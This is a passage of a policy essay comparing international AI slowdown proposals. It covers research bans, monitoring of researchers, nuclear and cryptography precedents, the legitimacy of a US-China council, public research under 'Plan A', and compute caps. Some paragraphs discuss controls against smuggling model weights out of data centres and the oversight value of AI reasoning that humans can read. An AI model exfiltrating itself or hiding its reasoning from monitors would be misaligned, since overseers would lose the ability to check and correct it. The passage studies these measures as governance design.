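The treaty allows American and Chinese officials to check compliance with the ban by interviewing researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work in related fields. The researcher's own government may supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. Inspectors may also monitor where these researchers work, and place auditors in organisations that do similar work or used to do AI research. The treaty protects whistleblowers from retaliation, and member countries offer asylum to them and their families.

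Article IX of an earlier draft, which accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also provided for monitoring researchers' "whereabouts". The November 2025 version dropped that word and narrowed the research ban. Article VIII of the earlier draft had restricted all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, whether or not it brought superintelligence closer.

The number of people affected depends on how broadly the authorities define the related fields. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the main chip companies, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The MIRI team thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute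 to the banned research. Officials could keep in touch with that many people without monitoring the general public. But a small group working on a new approach with ordinary computers might include people officials had not listed, and the MIRI team concedes that such efforts would be hard to detect.

Penalties would have to be severe enough to deter violations. A footnote in the agreement suggests that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The agreement's commentary also describes a less punitive precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. A similar program would make sense during a halt, which would put many AI researchers out of work and make them easier for secret projects to recruit.

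A government could misuse these powers to threaten a critic with prosecution for restricted research, collect a rival's trade secrets through interviews, or keep a troublesome scientist out of work. Scher and colleagues list the tracking of researchers among the parts of their plan open to authoritarian abuse, and propose the same safeguards as for monitoring data centres. Transparency, one of these safeguards, is especially difficult for a research ban because a regulator cannot describe a forbidden method precisely without teaching it. Researchers and courts might therefore have to work with vague rules. Multilateral control would help a scientist targeted by one government acting alone, but not one whom the US and Chinese governments both wanted to silence.

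Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, supports efforts to slow AI but finds this kind of policing alarming. He argues that being highly confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms would require a surveillance apparatus "much scarier" than the one needed to control chips. Work on algorithms is harder to detect because a few people can do it in an office, whereas a data centre takes up land and uses a lot of electricity. He expects that a committed government could enforce a research ban at home fairly effectively, as governments already do with some biological and chemical research. Checking that a rival state has no secret programme is much harder.

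Carlsmith calculates that if a leading country paused, a rival with 10% of its compute could catch up through better algorithms in a little over two years, and a rival with 1% in about four and a half. He assumes that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months. If it fell tenfold each year, the rate Ho gives, the same rivals would need one year and two years respectively. Carlsmith adds that a pause would probably slow the rival's progress too, because algorithmic research needs compute for experiments, though automated research could speed it up.

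His objection is most convincing for a halt that must be both long and nearly certain to hold. Interviews, a publication ban and the loss of funding would probably stop most researchers, who want a legal career, and so slow the field considerably. They would not prove that no secret group existed. Carlsmith thinks limits on compute, which governments would tighten as AI methods improved, could support a pause of at least a few years, but that the difficulty of policing algorithms might make a pause of decades unworkable. The MIRI team's milder methods may well be enough for a short halt, but during the long halt the team wants to prepare for, governments would face growing pressure to adopt harsher ones.

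### Nuclear secrecy and freedom of inquiry

Governments have restricted dangerous knowledge before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel secret by default. Under this "born secret" rule, even a private scientist could create a state secret by accident. The act set fines and prison terms for unauthorised disclosure. Congress revised it in 1954 to give a civilian nuclear industry access to some of the information.

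The courts have never settled whether the rule violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing what the magazine presented as the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case as moot before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher and colleagues present the rule as a precedent and acknowledge that its constitutionality is unresolved. An AI research ban would raise the same question in the United States, but it would cover a much larger body of work, most of it by people with no connection to weapons.

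The nuclear case shows that a state can keep a field of research under tight control for decades. Nuclear regulators had the advantage that a bomb design is useless without enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. Chips now play a similar part in AI, but AI regulators might lose this advantage because better algorithms could make large numbers of chips unnecessary, which is why the ban exists. Nuclear secrecy also began with a government programme that already held most of the secrets, whereas AI methods are in published papers and software that anyone can download, and many thousands of people know them.

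Cryptography, which the MIRI team also cites, is a closer comparison. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets American agencies forbid inventors to disclose or even use their own inventions, and officials have issued hundreds of such orders for cryptography. Export rules classified encryption as a munition until 1996. These controls hindered private use of a general-purpose technology, which supports the claim that restrictions can work. But encryption also protects bank transfers and private messages, and slowing its spread left ordinary people less secure. An AI ban would do similar harm if it held back cheaper or more efficient systems for harmless purposes.

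Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed on guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and ruled out some of the most dangerous ones. They did not forbid one another to teach or publish the underlying science. The MIRI agreement's ban on publication goes further, and it affects public debate about the regime itself. People arguing that the cap was too strict or too lax would need to know how much could be done with a given amount of compute, and part of that evidence would be secret.

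### Plan A's open research

The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to Plan A, would make nearly all frontier research public immediately, including algorithms, code and experiments. Nobody would need permission to discuss or teach an idea. The American and Chinese governments would still limit the rate of algorithmic progress and could ban particular methods, but they would enforce those rules in the data centres where companies train models.

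The research data centres would sort their information into separate databases. One would hold the finished models, some of the training data and a few other sensitive items, and no human could read it directly. Another would hold everything else, including code and the written reasoning of AI systems. Members of the public could request material from the second database, and anything that left the data centres would go into a public archive. They could also buy computing time in the data centres and run their own experiments on models still in training.

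The plan caps outgoing data at about one megabyte a second to keep anyone from smuggling out a model, and users would bid for shares of that bandwidth. Even with the entire connection, a thief would need nearly 12 days to copy out a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. That is not very long, so the plan also relies on other controls. A thief who disguised the model as ordinary research data would still leave a copy in the public archive for others to examine.

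Plan A would also monitor researchers, since the public archive would record everything they did with the research clusters. The archive would cover their work on the most powerful systems, but not their jobs elsewhere, their conversations or what they study on their own computers. A scientist who disliked the monitoring could avoid it by working on something else, whereas under the MIRI agreement it could continue after a researcher left AI for another job.

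The main gain is better oversight. To judge whether a new model is safe, officials must now rely largely on the company that made it, which has an obvious interest in the answer. *total research transparency would be nice* describes this problem at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks. Companies could redact the information they had given METR for its Frontier Risk Report, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss all the evidence. When the staff could talk to more of their peers, they heard many considerations they had missed. Under Plan A, those outsiders could have examined the evidence from the start.

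Openness would also make the regime harder to abuse. If a company complained that a regulator was punishing it for political reasons, judges and journalists could look at the same research as the regulator and decide who was right. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms if competitors could copy them immediately. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives the example of AI systems that reason in text humans can read. A company might now gain a commercial advantage by developing a more efficient system whose reasoning nobody can follow. If it had to publish the method, it would give up the safety benefit of readable reasoning for little commercial gain.

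Under full transparency, secret projects could also read the research. The plan's rough guess is that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to them in that case, compared with 47% if researchers worked behind a security barrier and released only filtered reports, and 14% under the strictest alternative. The plan stresses that these guesses do not come from security experts. If the percentages refer to orders of magnitude, a tenfold gain in efficiency at the official projects would give a secret project a gain of about 4.7-fold, 3-fold or 1.4-fold, respectively.

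Filtering would therefore protect less than it might seem to, because researchers still remember what they have learned when they go home. The strictest alternative achieves its low figure by confining researchers and auditors to the data centre and cutting off their communication with the outside world. That would restrict them far more than anything in the MIRI agreement, and outsiders would have to trust the auditors almost completely.

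Plan A prefers openness because it treats bad regulation as a greater danger than secret projects. That judgement depends on keeping progress slow. If the compute needed to train a given model fell threefold every year, one that took 10^26 FLOP at the start would take about 1.7 × 10^21 after ten years. A single H100 could do that in about seven weeks, and the method would be public. Plan A's limits on what companies may develop therefore serve much of the purpose that secrecy serves in the MIRI agreement, but they do not bind a mathematician working with a few ordinary computers. If such a person published a breakthrough, governments could ban its use in large data centres but could not withdraw it from circulation.

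Publication might also discourage some safety work. A company that had to publish every embarrassing test result might run fewer tests, or choose tests its models were likely to pass. The plan predicts that the leading companies and much of the US executive branch would oppose full transparency because it would reveal the companies' methods to competitors and to China.

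## Who decides what is allowed, and by what right

Under both plans, somebody must judge which training methods are too dangerous, which projects may go ahead and when a limit may rise. These judgements would affect people in every country, most of whom would have no vote on them. Whether those people ought to accept the results anyway is a question of legitimacy, which political theorists have long discussed about bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Security Council.

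### What gives an international body the right to rule

An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it really has that right. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Buchanan and Keohane focus on the normative sense. They argue that a legitimate institution's officials must be morally justified in making rules and penalizing disobedience, and that the people subject to those rules must have a moral reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whatever they think of a particular rule. Someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules, for example, has a reason to follow even those they consider useless.

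A slowdown regime would need support that doesn't depend on agreement with each decision, because officials judging unfamiliar technology will sometimes forbid harmless work or approve something risky. If governments complied only with decisions they agreed with, the first serious dispute could end the regime.

Legitimacy is a lower standard than justice. Buchanan and Keohane point out that people disagree too much about justice to use it as a shared test, and that progress towards justice requires effective institutions. A flawed institution can therefore deserve support while its critics try to reform it. But being useful does not make an institution legitimate, since a country may benefit from obeying an organisation that has no right to give it orders.

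Buchanan and Keohane argue that the consent of governments is not enough to make an international institution legitimate, because many governments are undemocratic and systematically violate the rights of the people they sign for. Consent can also be merely nominal. For example, poor countries accepted new rules in the Uruguay Round of trade talks (1986–94) when their alternatives were very unattractive. But it would be unrealistic to hold international bodies to the democratic standards of a state. Buchanan and Keohane take a middle position, which requires, among other things, that people and organisations outside an institution be able to help examine and revise its goals.

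Four tests for a slowdown regime follow from this discussion:

- Consent: could a country refuse to join, or leave later, without ruinous costs?
- Accountability: can anyone outside the governing body remove or penalise the people who run it?
- Transparency: can outsiders learn what the body decided and on what evidence?
- Contestability: can someone harmed by a decision challenge it before anyone other than the people who made it?

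Supporters of a narrow regime could appeal to an easier standard. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are undemocratic and were not created by a free and fair agreement. On that view, a council of two governments might have the right to rule if it prevented a catastrophe that nobody else could prevent. But people disagree about how likely the catastrophe is and whether such a council would prevent it. Outsiders could accept the argument only if they could check the evidence for it, so a regime that relies on its results for legitimacy needs more transparency.

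The MIRI agreement may also need to meet a stricter standard than Buchanan and Keohane's, which they designed for institutions that generally have no coercive power. The agreement allows its members to use force as a last resort, which makes it more like a state.

### The Executive Council

Scher and colleagues would start with only the United States and China because no AI agreement can work without them, and because an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties must approve a change. For example, if each member independently accepts a sensible proposal 90% of the time and all must agree, two members would adopt it 81% of the time, five members 59% and fifteen members 21%.

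However, this problem comes from requiring unanimity, not from size alone. A proposal that needed the approval of the United States, China and a majority of thirteen other members would still pass about 81% of the time, because a majority of the thirteen would almost always be in favour. Real governments influence one another, and a larger body takes longer to meet and argue. Even so, the need for speed is a weak reason to deny everyone else a vote.

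The promise to widen the Council is not binding. Scher and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of new members to negotiation, where each country's bargaining position would matter. A country that makes essential chip equipment might get a seat, while a populous country with little AI industry might not. Until it expands, the Council can invite countries it chooses to join its debates and see sensitive information.

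Suppose a Brazilian university wants to use 10^23 FLOP to train a language model for Portuguese. An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve the run in writing. The draft sets no deadline for their answer and does not require them to give reasons. If the American inspector refuses, Brazil can raise a formal concern with the United States, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If Brazil is still dissatisfied, it can ask the Executive Council to rule. But the Council decides by consensus and the United States is a member, so the United States can block a ruling against itself.

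The same difficulty affects inspections. Any member country can request one at a suspicious site, but the Council must approve it unanimously. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Other countries would have no veto and could face up to 20 inspections a year, although they would have a say in who the inspectors are. The two powers would still watch each other through their intelligence agencies. The Technical Body must also give them all its information unfiltered, a right no other member has. The Director-General may share details with other members or the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

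The amendment process fails the test of consent most clearly. The Council must send its proposals to all members and explain them. Other countries can suggest changes, but the Council may ignore them, and an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees to it. Scher and colleagues write that revisions require substantial support from the parties, but in their draft two governments could rewrite the duties of every other country that signed. A conference of all members would review the agreement every three years but could not change it.

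A country that disliked an amendment could leave, but it would have to disable its larger AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or hand them over to a custodian that the Council approves. The draft counts a chip as advanced if it is made with 28-nanometre technology, which dates from about 2011, or anything newer. Withdrawal could therefore force South Korea, the home of Samsung and SK Hynix, to give up one of its main industries. Countries that stayed out from the beginning would be restricted too, because non-members may not own the kinds of AI chips and factories that the agreement places under supervision. For most countries, consent would resemble that of the poor countries in the Uruguay Round.

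Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but probably could not sign the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, as it already does under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Beijing, which claims Taiwan as its territory, would then have a veto over the rules for Taiwan's most important industry.

The consensus requirement protects other countries a little, because neither power could tighten the rules alone. But this protection disappears when the two powers want the same thing. Americans could vote out their president, and the Council could recall the Director-General if both members agreed, but people elsewhere could not remove anyone who governed them.

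MIRI has also published a broader alternative, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. This earlier version accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and borrows its structure from the bodies that oversee chemical weapons and nuclear energy.

| Decision | Earlier draft | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the Council | 15 countries: the 5 permanent members of the UN Security Council and 10 elected ones | The United States and China at first |
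| Who sets policy and the budget | A conference of all members, with one vote each | The Council, by consensus |
| Who approves a short-notice inspection | A majority of the Council | The whole Council |
| What a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs | A report; 30 days without an answer count as approval | Approval by American and Chinese inspectors |
| Who pays | All members | Members of the Council |

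Under the earlier draft, the Brazilian university could start training if the agency had not answered within 30 days. The agency could extend the deadline, but Brazil could appeal excessive delay. The ten elected countries, voting together, could also appoint the Director-General against the wishes of the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France.

This draft does far better on consent and contestability, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China signing it. According to its annotations, a more centralised organisation requires more trust between its members, and a treaty between two countries would meet each country's needs while limiting its autonomy less. The broader structure is meant for a world in which leaders everywhere have recognised the danger.

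The United States and China could compromise by keeping their vetoes over the main thresholds but letting an independent panel hear complaints about particular decisions. A refusal could remain in force during the appeal, so the panel would not slow the response to an emergency. The rules could also require inspectors to give reasons and meet a deadline. Brazil would still have no vote on the limit itself, but the university would get an answer and could complain to the panel.

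### Bargaining between presidents in Plan A

Plan A has no equivalent of the Executive Council. To illustrate how the Consortium would settle a dispute, the AI Futures Project imagines a case set in 2031. A Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning, which would let AI systems learn new skills on the job from fairly small amounts of data. Because research is public, companies and non-profits around the world soon notice.

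The method could be worth a great deal of money. But developers test models before release, and a model that kept learning afterwards could acquire untested abilities. Any secret AI project could also copy the method. Chinese regulators consider it acceptable, while American regulators and independent assessors want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban, provided the United States adopts it too. Regulators work out the details. More generally, governments in the scenario ban a practice everywhere once "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers it unsafe.

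In the same case, the MIRI agreement would let the United States block continual learning without a phone call. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, and any member of the Council can veto an addition to it. A veto preserves the existing rules, so it favours the more cautious government when those rules forbid new methods. Plan A seems to allow a method until governments agree to ban it, so the more cautious government would have to persuade, pay or threaten the other.

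The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes Plan A as only half a deal. The plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute and could destroy it, but it has no procedure for deciding what companies may do with that compute. Agreements normally limit what the stronger side can force on the weaker. WTO rules, for example, let a country win a trade dispute that it might lose in a contest of power. The critic doubts that the gap is an oversight, since a procedure acceptable to the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and neither would give a third country the deciding vote.

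Bargaining power also doesn't make a government wise. In the scenario, the Consortium chooses to release only models that are bad at AI research, checks the growing workforce of robots, and pauses AI progress at one point. The critic cannot tell whether the Consortium's good judgement is a forecast or a hope. The AI Futures Project calls the plan plausible enough to aim for, which leaves the question open. The deal would be much less attractive if it led to good decisions only when the right people were in power.

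One of Plan A's authors replied that the AI Futures Project had debated how much structure to include and still thought its choice was best. The author invited critics to suggest something better than power politics and said the group might work on a procedure later. Even without one, governments that could see each other's research and deter a breakdown would settle problems case by case and be better off than they are now.

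The critic answered that the lack of structure would make governments reluctant to sign. A leader in Beijing or Washington would have to put much of their country's economy at the mercy of its greatest rival. The danger from AI might seem vague next to this definite new vulnerability. Before accepting it, leaders would want to know how the two sides would resolve a disagreement without destroying each other's data centres.

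Arms control provides some evidence on both sides. Washington and Moscow implemented and verified their nuclear treaties themselves, with no international agency in charge, so rivals do sometimes sign agreements without one. But START I's negotiators had made the main decisions before anyone signed, such as limiting each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Plan A's members would have to keep making such decisions as the technology changed, and the critic is probably right that it would be hard to persuade governments to accept such an open-ended deal.

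Plan A should also be compared with a version of itself that has a decision procedure, not just with the present. It does improve on the present, since two presidents who argue about the same public evidence are in a better position than two who rely on spies and company press releases. The procedure could be modest. The governments could suspend a disputed method for 90 days, publish each side's reasons, and ask scientists from other countries for an opinion before the presidents make the final decision. Everyone else would then know what the presidents were arguing about and have time to object.

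A procedure can fail too. The WTO's appeals body lost the ability to hear new cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. A powerful member can abandon rules it no longer likes, though this usually takes time and other countries can see it happening.

Plan A passes the transparency test far more easily than the MIRI agreement, at least for the science. A researcher in Nairobi could read about the Chinese result and publish an objection, but nobody would have to answer it, and the decisive conversation would happen on a private line. An Indian company that had invested in continual learning would lose its investment without a hearing. India could complain, but its influence would depend on what it could offer or threaten.

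Under either plan, the two leading powers might also agree to terms that harm everyone else. A commenter on the critique argued that any plan with safeguards for outsiders has a similar version without them, which the governments in charge would prefer. They could, for example, drop the privacy rules while keeping every measure that protects them from each other. Plan A's author replied that power can be more or less concentrated, and that a group of governments that includes real democracies is far better than one global dictator. That is true, but the critic doubts that democracies other than the United States would have any real say, because China would object if it could be outvoted.

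### Why rivals lack a neutral referee

A regime that allows some AI development also needs someone to judge whether the next step is safe. Carlsmith thinks this is manageable within a country. A company can submit its evidence to a regulator, which sees its secrets but does not compete with it. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator likewise would not need to develop AI. Several companies could keep competing, and the power to approve AI would remain separate from the power to use it.

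Rival countries have no such regulator. Suppose an American laboratory asks an international agency to approve its next model, and the agency's staff need to study the methods behind it. Some of the staff come from China, and others might secretly work for China, so the US government would expect the methods to leak at once. A leak would end the laboratory's lead and help any hidden project, so a slowdown could not last as long.

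According to Carlsmith, this difficulty pushes governments towards centralisation. They could put their work into one joint project, sometimes called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, whose members would have no secrets from one another. Or one country or alliance could become strong enough to impose limits on the rest without showing them anything. In both cases, those who decide which AI is safe would also control the most powerful AI, which is one of Carlsmith's central worries about slowing AI internationally.

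McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, see the same problem as a reason to give up on treaties. They argue that inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which governments are very unlikely to grant. They also ask who would decide what counts as "safe" or "fair", since people disagree about this even within one country. They fear that other countries might press the United States to give up some of its free speech protections.

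Their argument about access has weakened since they wrote. They noted that companies had refused to let government safety institutes test models early, but in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Still, a company admitting evaluators it chose is different from a government admitting its rival's evaluators. Who defines "safe" also matters less for a fixed limit such as 10^24 FLOP, which inspectors can apply without agreeing on values. It becomes important when somebody has to choose or change the limit, or judge a method like continual learning.

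The MIRI agreement largely avoids the need for a referee because it permits so little. American and Chinese inspectors would see the code for medium-sized training runs, but those runs could use only approved methods, so there should be few valuable secrets to steal. The problem would return when governments wanted to end the halt. One condition Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting it is a globally monitored AI development project, which could become the kind of joint project that worries Carlsmith.

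Plan A instead removes the secrets by requiring companies to publish their research. The blogger hardlyworking1 writes in *Executive summary* that this rule takes effect after a worldwide pause in training and long negotiations. Assessors then have little left to leak, and several companies can continue to develop AI. Carlsmith thinks this kind of sharing is possible, but that countries would be hard to persuade, especially the leading one. That country would have to give up its existing advantage in algorithms, not just stop extending it, and would not get it back if the deal collapsed.

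Publication solves only part of the problem, because a referee must be impartial as well as informed. In the 2031 example, American and Chinese regulators look at the same results and reach opposite conclusions. Their disagreement may be sincere, but each side also has a stake in the answer because a Chinese company made the discovery. Carlsmith mentions other options, including AI-assisted evaluation and more neutral assessors, though governments would have to find assessors whom both sides trusted.

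### Proposals for a wider say

One proposal is to ask ordinary people. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, call for a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Citizens' assemblies usually consist of people chosen by lot who hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations.

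Landemore and Tang think that AI companies and governments are in a similar position to the hunters in a parable from Rousseau. The hunters can catch a stag if all of them keep to their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, which is a small but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, and each settles for a hare only if they expect others to desert. Likewise, Landemore and Tang think, companies and governments would all prefer a shared slowdown to a race but fear being the only one to slow down. Such a group needs a way to verify what everyone is doing and a witness whom everyone believes, but not a world government to coerce it. Evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own safety thresholds, cannot reassure a rival government.

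Carlsmith uses the same comparison and adds numbers. Suppose a country expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. The country has a reason to race if its rival is racing, but it does better to hold back if its rival is holding back, because racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%. The two sides can stay in a race or stay in mutual restraint, depending on what each believes about the other.

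A trusted witness could therefore make a real difference, but only between governments that accept something like these numbers. Carlsmith warns that a government that does not believe in the danger may race whatever the others do. An assembly could not reassure such a government, because it would not be racing mainly out of fear of its rival. An assembly might change voters' opinions, but that would take longer and have less effect in China.

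An assembly would have a better claim to speak for the world than a council of two governments. If organisers drew 1,000 members in proportion to population, about 170 would come from China, 180 from India and 40 from the United States. Most countries would have only a few members or none, but nobody would owe a seat to military or economic power. The US government would have a reason to ignore the assembly's conclusions, because China and India would each have far more members than the United States.

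The members' independence would be hard to guarantee. A member from an authoritarian country might fear punishment at home for how they voted, and whoever chose the experts could influence the outcome. Nobody has agreed to be represented by members chosen by lot, and nobody can vote them out. Members also could not safely be given trade secrets or forbidden research, so an assembly would work better with Plan A's public research than with the MIRI agreement. It would be most useful for questions of value, such as how much risk to accept in return for earlier medical advances, and least useful for judging whether a particular training method is dangerous.

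Governments have begun to call for slower AI, though not for a common authority. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, accompanies an account of the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. On Monday, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls. Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern the technology. On Wednesday, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

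These statements show that support for limits extends beyond a few researchers, but they do not give anyone the authority to impose limits. The 22 countries make up about a ninth of the UN's members, and a declaration about human control does not specify who would exercise it. Aguirre responded by asking every country to immediately adopt licensing, legal liability and a halt to the most dangerous research. Such national laws would have a clearer source of authority, since each government would regulate its own market, but they would not settle disputes between governments.

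China says it wants broader rules. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes a Chinese statement in favour of writing AI rules with all countries under the United Nations. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said AI should not be a "solo performance" by one country and criticised governments that stretch the idea of national security too far (Fortune, 2026). The day before the announcements there, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan and Indonesia, but no Western country, according to The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*.

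China's support for wide participation may be partly a way to gain influence, and nothing suggests that China would let the new organisation overrule it. Still, the organisation would make a deal between just China and the United States more awkward. Beijing would have to tell Brazil and Indonesia that they could join an organisation for cooperation on AI but could not vote on the most important rules. Before any such deal, Washington would have to accept the idea of international rules.

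## How a cap could fix today's ranking of countries and companies

Critics fear that a cap on AI would keep the leading countries and companies ahead, because everyone else would lose the chance to catch up. Other people, mostly in the United States, fear that the leaders would lose their advantage. One treaty can do both, because a cap affects existing models, new training and chips differently.

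### Who is ahead in late 2026

The best models open to the public come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI merges many tests into a single index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of these, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was about six months behind. The gap used to be wider, at 5 to 22 months by Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, cited in CFG's *Beyond the binary*. It also varies by skill, and in October 2026 Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.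 Raschka's comparison leaves out any stronger models that companies keep for their own use.

The American lead in chips is much larger. In Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, which covered only a minority of the world's total, the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China had 15%. Anthropic, in a paper on competition with China up to 2028, calls compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models.

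### How a cap preserves an advantage

Under the MIRI agreement, companies could keep using their existing models and, with approval, train them further, up to 10^23 FLOP. A company that already owned a strong model could therefore keep teaching it new skills, while a newcomer would have to start with a weaker one. Owners could also keep using their chips, under inspection. A company with 100,000 chips can serve about ten times as many people as one running the same model on 10,000.

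Open-weight models reduce this advantage. If a halt began now, a company in São Paulo could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and stay about three months behind today's best public models. It would still need enough chips to serve its customers, but it would be much closer to the leaders than if the halt had begun in 2024.

The cap on new training is harder for a newcomer to get around. By 2025, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP, at least ten times the limit the treaty would set. Better training methods partly make up for this gap. If they have cut the compute needed for a given level of capability threefold each year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a run of 10^24 FLOP now achieves what would have taken about 6 × 10^25 then, which should be enough to beat GPT-4. Scher and colleagues also expect models trained at the limit to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes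 effect.

That would not be enough to match the best models of 2026. If one of them took 10^26 FLOP to train with equally good methods, the newcomer would have a hundredth of its compute. At a threefold improvement a year, better methods would normally close that gap in about four years. The research ban would stop most of that progress, so the gap could last as long as the halt. A compute cap without a research ban would do much less to preserve the ranking.

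The treaty's ban on chip research would also protect the positions of TSMC and Nvidia. The work Chinese manufacturers need to do to reach TSMC's level might count as forbidden research.

Licensing burdens small companies more than large ones. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander guesses that Plan A's rules would raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent. He says the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year, so a 5% increase would set buyers back by only about seven weeks. A company pays that increase in proportion to the chips it buys, but lawyers, secure buildings and time spent with inspectors cost money however few chips it has. If these fixed costs came to $1 million a year, they would double the costs of a laboratory that spends $1 million on computing and add 0.1% for a company that spends $1 billion. The MIRI agreement exempts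 the smallest users, so the burden would be heaviest for those just above its limits.

The way governments distribute permits under Plan A's tradable compute limits would affect who profits from the shortage. The AI Futures Project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier, who works at a leading AI company, objecting to "state-administered scarcity rents", income that exists only because the government restricts supply. If governments gave permits away in proportion to the chips each company already had, the current leaders would receive most of the value. An auction would bring the money to the public instead. Krier mentions that permit revenues fund payments of $1 million a year per American in the plan's 2035, which suggests that the government would sell the permits. Google would then have to pay for its permits, though a start-up would still have to outbid it.

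### The nuclear precedent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the main example of an agreement that gives countries different rights according to what they had on a certain date. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections to check that they comply.

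They receive two promises in return. Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to helping one another develop it. Article VI requires every member, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no deadline for disarmament. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 in 2025, mostly through American and Russian cuts, but all five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty still have nuclear weapons, and China is building more. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so countries without the bomb could no longer put pressure on the five by threatening to let it expire. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the five must bring disarmament talks to a conclusion, not merely hold them, but they have not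 done so.

India refused to sign the treaty and tested nuclear weapons. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, defended this in a 1998 article called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. China itself condemned the treaty as discriminatory for years before joining in 1992. Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Still, about 190 countries accepted the unequal terms, partly because they wanted their neighbours to be bound too. The treaty worked for most of the world despite its inequality, but that inequality gave capable countries that resented it a reason to stay out, and some of them built nuclear weapons.

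The MIRI agreement would similarly separate those who had trained large models before a certain date from those who had not. It would also offer the second group peaceful uses and an uncertain end date. But it would restrict the leaders far more than the nuclear treaty does. The five nuclear powers could keep making bombs, and the world's stock of warheads rose for about 16 years after the treaty took effect. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China would have to stop large training runs as well.

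An AI cap could harm everyone else more than forgoing nuclear weapons did. Germany and Japan became rich without nuclear weapons because their industries did not need them. Industry needs AI, so a country restricted to weaker models might lose income as well as military power. Civilian uranium can also be distinguished from weapons material by its enrichment level. Most power stations use fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons typically need about 90%. No comparable measurement separates civilian AI models from military ones.

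Plan A resembles the nuclear treaty less, because it has no permanent class of countries allowed to own frontier models. Its closest equivalent to the five nuclear powers is the two governments that control the ceiling. A country negotiating either deal could still insist on something firmer than Article VI's promise to negotiate, such as an expiry date or a guaranteed share of the world's compute.

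### When a cap erases a lead

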